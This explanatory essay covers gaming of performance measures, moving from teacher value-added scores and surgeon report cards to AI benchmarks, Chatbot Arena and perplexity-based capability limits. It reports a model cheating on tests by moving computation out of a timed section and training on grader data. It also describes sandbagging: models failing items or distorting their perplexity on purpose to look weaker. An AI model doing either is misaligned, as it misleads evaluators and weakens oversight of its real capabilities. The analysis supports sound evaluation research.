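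Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models*, replied that recent experiments and studies of staff changes had addressed many of these concerns, including the one about causation. Pivovarova and colleagues (2016), in *Value-Added Models (VAMs)*, sided with the association and objected that the experiments had randomised pupils only within schools. They also cited studies in which value-added estimates had correlations below 0.4 with observers' ratings of the same teachers' lessons. Correlations this low could arise because observers notice aspects of teaching that tests miss, or because either measure is very noisy, so they do not show which measure is wrong.

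Teachers can matter even if they account for only 1% to 14% of the variance in scores, and that range is compatible with what Chetty and colleagues found. The square root of a variance share gives the size of a typical difference, so these shares correspond to teacher effects with standard deviations of about 0.10 to 0.37. The standard deviation of 0.14 that Chetty and colleagues reported for maths corresponds to a share of 2%. In a companion study, they estimated that one year with a teacher one standard deviation above average raises a pupil's earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. That gain is small for one pupil but large when added up over a whole class and many years.

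The New York records used in those studies mostly predate the use of value-added estimates in teachers' evaluations, so they cannot show how well the estimates work once teachers know their jobs depend on them.

### A score nobody could check

Houston's school district used value-added scores to help decide whether to dismiss teachers, and the teachers' union sued. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its algorithms as trade secrets. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed one claim to go to trial: that the district had denied teachers due process because they had no way to check their scores for errors. The judge rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, since the US constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

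The main issue in the case was possible mistakes in the calculation, which can harm a teacher even if sorting causes no bias. The ruling also described how hard such mistakes were to correct. The district would not recalculate one teacher's score, because a new analysis could change everyone else's.

Epoch AI's index has the same difficulty, because each score depends on the rest of the pool. If a contract or legal limit depended on such an index, the evaluator would need to freeze one version, let an independent party rerun it, and have a rule for what happens to other developers' scores when one developer wins an appeal.

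### Gains in Washington, no effect nationally

Washington, DC, introduced a teacher evaluation scheme called IMPACT in 2009. Teachers with the lowest rating lost their jobs immediately, and those with the second-lowest rating lost theirs if they did not improve within a year. Teachers with the highest rating received bonuses, and those who earned it for a second year received a large permanent pay rise. Value-added estimates initially made up half the score for teachers of tested grades and subjects, but most teachers had no such estimate, and their scores depended mainly on classroom observations.

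Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers who scored just below a cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally good, but only one faced the threat of dismissal or the prospect of a permanent pay rise. The threat raised voluntary departures among low-rated teachers by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. The prospect of a pay rise improved high scorers' performance by 0.24 standard deviations.

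These improvements are in the IMPACT score itself, which teachers had a reason to raise. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) looked at pupils' results instead. When low-rated teachers left, their replacements raised achievement by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. This is good evidence that the scheme helped pupils, although neither study can separate the effect of value-added estimates from that of the observations.

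The national reforms did much less. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) compared states that introduced new evaluation systems at different times. The researchers found no average effect on achievement and could rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. They also found little evidence that more rigorous systems did better.

One likely reason for the contrast is that most states seldom acted on the ratings, and a measure can't do much good or harm if nearly everyone passes. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting the Widget Effect*, collected ratings from 24 states that had reformed their teacher evaluation systems. In the vast majority of these states, fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating.

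### Cheating and inflated scores

Stakes can also make the test scores themselves less trustworthy. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago's records for classes with suspicious strings of identical answers and large gains that vanished the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that even small changes in incentives noticeably increased cheating.

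When a teacher inflates pupils' scores, value-added models underrate the honest teacher who has those pupils the next year. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher changes answers and raises the class's average by 0.30 standard deviations. With South Carolina's coefficient of 0.787 on prior scores, the regression raises its prediction for these pupils' fifth-grade scores by 0.24 standard deviations. The pupils have not learned anything extra, so their fifth-grade teacher's estimate will be 0.24 too low.

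Even when nobody cheats, rising scores can overstate learning. After Chicago tied consequences to one test, pupils' results on it rose sharply, but *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found no comparable gain on a state test that carried none. Teachers had concentrated on skills specific to the test that counted. An AI evaluator can check for a similar effect by keeping some tests that carry no rewards and comparing progress on them with progress on the rewarded tests.

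In AI evaluation, the model itself may cheat. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two tricks that it had not seen in these tests before. In a test of how far the model could speed up a training program, the model moved the computation to a function outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. A statistical adjustment would not have caught either trick. Anthropic removed the invalid attempts from the final scores, and people checked every attempt that had earned a top score.

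### Changing the patients or their records

Surgeons ranked by raw death rates have reason to avoid very sick patients. Adjusting the rates for how sick patients are creates another incentive, because a surgeon can then benefit from patients who look sicker on paper than they are.

The New York tables of heart surgeons described earlier are a documented example. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% between 1989 and 1991, and that several other risk factors became much more common. It estimated that these increases accounted for about two-fifths of the state's apparent improvement in adjusted mortality. Some of the new diagnoses may have been accurate ones that hospitals had previously neglected to record, but more complete records can lower adjusted mortality even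 when surgery has not improved.

Small changes in recording can lower a surgeon's adjusted death rate. Suppose a surgeon loses 5 of 200 patients, as many as the formula predicts. The adjusted rate is then the state average of 2.99%. If the surgeon records lung disease in 20 more patients, and this raises each one's predicted risk from 2.5% to 5.5%, expected deaths rise from 5 to 5.6. The adjusted rate falls to 5 / 5.6 × 2.99 = 2.67%, although the same patients received the same care.

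Re-estimating the formula removes only part of this advantage. If many surgeons start recording mild lung disease, the diagnosis will predict death less strongly, and the new formula will add less risk for it. A surgeon who honestly records only serious cases will then be at a disadvantage, because the formula will add too little risk for those patients.

Adjustment should make surgeons more willing to take sick patients, because it allows for more deaths among them, but surgeons can still gain by avoiding patients who show signs of risk that the formula leaves out. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that public reports on surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania led providers to select healthier patients. The reports also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they raised spending and worsened outcomes, especially for sicker patients.

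Schools can change their case mix too. Jacob found that Chicago schools responded to the new stakes by placing more pupils in special education, where their scores often did not count.

### Making prompts look harder

An AI developer could do the equivalent by making prompts look harder than they are. None of the studies cited here documents this, so what follows is an inference from hospitals and schools.

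A developer could exploit any label that depends on its own product. If the evaluator measures difficulty by prompt length, for example, a coding tool that adds pages of standard instructions to each request will seem to receive harder tasks.

When difficulty estimates are based on AI models' answers, a developer can game them in a different way, by having its older AI models fail items on purpose. Suppose an evaluator predicts success on each item from the share of ten other AI models that solve it. On a set of 20 items, five of the ten solve every item, and two of those five are older models from the developer under evaluation. The developer's new AI model solves ten items, as predicted. If the two older models had deliberately failed all 20, the predicted rate would have fallen from 50% to 30%, and the new model would have beaten its prediction by four items. The simplest protection is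 to exclude all of a developer's other AI models when estimating difficulty for one of them.

An AI model could also decline tasks that it is likely to fail. Dropping refusals from the results would reward this, but counting every refusal as a failure would penalise the model for justified refusals of harmful requests. Evaluators can avoid both problems by removing harmful requests before testing and counting any refusal of the remaining tasks as a failure.

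An evaluator could check for exaggerated labels by looking for a sudden rise in the share of a developer's prompts labelled hard after adjusted scores start to affect rewards and penalties. The reference AI model from the placebo test described earlier could then attempt prompts from before and after the rise. If its success rate is the same on both sets, the rise probably reflects a change in labelling rather than harder prompts.

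### Which improvements does a benchmark reward?

Developers may also respond honestly to a benchmark by working on whatever raises the score most cheaply. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analysed this with a theory that economists developed for employees whose jobs have several parts. An evaluator announces a weight for each item, and the developer decides how much to spend on improving each one. For a single item, the weight that does the most good overall is:

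weight = social value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how much the score rises for a given cost. Suppose an item has a social value of 1 and an improvability of 2. If risk aversion times noise is 0.5, the item's best weight is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If more noise raises that product to 2, the best weight falls to 0.5. The formula resembles shrinkage, but it discounts noisy items because they expose the developer to the risk of paying for an improvement that doesn't show up in the score.

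Haupt and colleagues then estimated the cheapest way to improve each item in a standard collection of benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains an AI model on example answers, was cheapest for half the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for 14%. They concluded that an equally weighted average would steer developers towards items that respond to fine-tuning. The estimates come from AI models with 4 billion parameters, so the exact shares may differ for frontier models, which are far larger.

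The target mix therefore affects the ranking, and an evaluator who matches it to current users also influences what developers improve for future users. Item response theory influences developers in the same way when it gives more weight to items with steep slopes, and those items may measure ability precisely without testing anything useful.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers advertise their rankings on Chatbot Arena, so a few rating points can be valuable. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 AI models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4, and could choose which results to publish. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

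Publishing the best of many results exploits the winner's curse described earlier. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of more than 100 points. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of this gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes arrived.

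Arena's ratings use a scale borrowed from chess, on which every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. An 11-point lead gives a 51.6% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives 64%.

A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 equally good variants would then be about 14 points too high on average.

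But new votes remove only the part of a variant's lead that came from luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. After 3,000 votes each, the variant with the highest score will appear about 24 points better than the average variant. About 17 of those points are real and 7 are luck. More votes will remove the 7 points, but the developer will still be about 17 points ahead of an equally good competitor that tested only one variant.

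Arena considers this legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best AI model. That is reasonable if voters' preferences match what users need and the developer releases the same variant. Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed the developer would do so. If either condition fails, selecting among 27 variants could produce an AI model that is better at winning votes but no better at anything else.

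### Unequal data and retired AI models

The two sides also disagreed about who receives the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that 19.2% of it had gone to Google, 20.4% to OpenAI, 29.7% to 83 AI models with downloadable weights, and 8.9% to another 41 that were fully open-source. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% and that the paper had left out many of them. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the paper's two groups of models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

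More data from Arena can help a developer train a model to do well on the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the live ratings would change. The objection is sound, but the experiment does show that training on one site's prompts can greatly improve results on similar prompts.

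Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 AI models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can affect ratings because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the chance of one AI model beating another stays the same. If users' prompts become harder, a retired AI model's rating still reflects only the old prompts, while its former competitors' ratings also reflect the new ones. These ratings are hard to compare when few shared opponents link the two periods.

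Arena promised to mark retired AI models clearly and to state that every developer may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, but by the same rough calculation, the score of the best of ten equal variants would still be about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes each.

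In its reply, Arena did not accept the paper's main demand, that the site permanently publish every private result. It said it had always published results only for publicly available AI models. Arena has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a financial relationship with some of the developers it ranks.

### What Anthropic's index can rule out

Adjusted scores also inform safety decisions. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must judge whether an AI model could replace its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

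Anthropic tracks its internal version of the Epoch index to look for such a change. According to the Mythos Preview card, AI is unlikely to be speeding up progress if capabilities are not improving faster than before. If they are, Anthropic has to investigate why, because more staff, better tools or more computing power could also be the cause.

For Mythos Preview, the index did rise faster. Anthropic fitted one straight line to earlier AI models and another to later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of this part of the card, gives the results for three ways of splitting the data:

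| Later period begins with | Earlier slope, points per year | Later slope, points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The largest ratio is the least reliable, because its later line covers the shortest period. If two AI models appear two months apart, an error of 3 points in one score changes the slope between them by 18 points a year. The score for Mythos Preview was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. A shortage of hard tests could also hide a real acceleration, which would be more dangerous if the measure were meant to rule out acceleration.

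Anthropic attributed the faster rise to causes other than AI-driven research and concluded that the AI model had not reached the threshold. The index could not be used to confirm or rule this out, because it does not measure what caused the improvement.

Anthropic's other tests could not settle the question either. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks no longer provided evidence that it fell short. In a survey of 18 staff, one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. The decision rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on how the model performed in daily work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was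 difficult to explain to outsiders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still tracks the index alongside internal measures of how much AI speeds up research. It judges the risk from automated research to be low, partly because the AI model remains well below Anthropic's own researchers, and reports that METR's external testing agreed. In the card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A capability index does not measure such incidents.

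### Perplexity as a common limit

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a shared measure that could limit what every developer builds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing AI models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from a huge collection of data. The calculation uses the probability that an AI model gave to each token that actually came next:

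loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

An AI model that gives every actual token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better for both measures. If every AI model predicts the same unseen text, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how difficult the text is.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the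 first limit should be, who would enforce it or what the penalty would be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures, which 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show how much this matters. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

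Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might have permitted most of the progress between the two models.

Ivanov tried to measure this leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, index scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores did (interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether they do, especially if a limit pushed developers to put more effort into later training.

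Kaplan also objects that developers facing a limit on pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Kaplan also warned that developers could easily manipulate the measure. Unlike a leaderboard, which gives developers a reason to make their models look stronger than they are, a limit would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

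A less obvious version would also work. Suppose an AI model has a loss of 1.0, and its developer makes it assign a one-in-a-billion probability to 1% of tokens and predict the rest as before. Its loss rises to 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 1.20, and its perplexity rises from 2.7 to 3.3. Most of its work is little affected.

Honestly reported figures from different developers may not be comparable either, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If two AI models have the same total loss of 300 on a passage, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 3.3 and 4.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also create a common set of texts fairly easily.

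They support a limit even in its present form, because it would slow development and developers could improve the rules later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it, so they would also restrict progress on those methods.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argues that the share of development work done by AI and people's ability to monitor it deserve as much attention as the usual performance measures.

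A capability index would include the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but a developer could lower its AI model's index value by making the model fail benchmark questions on purpose. Auditors of either measure would therefore need access to the model. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, briefly train the model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden.
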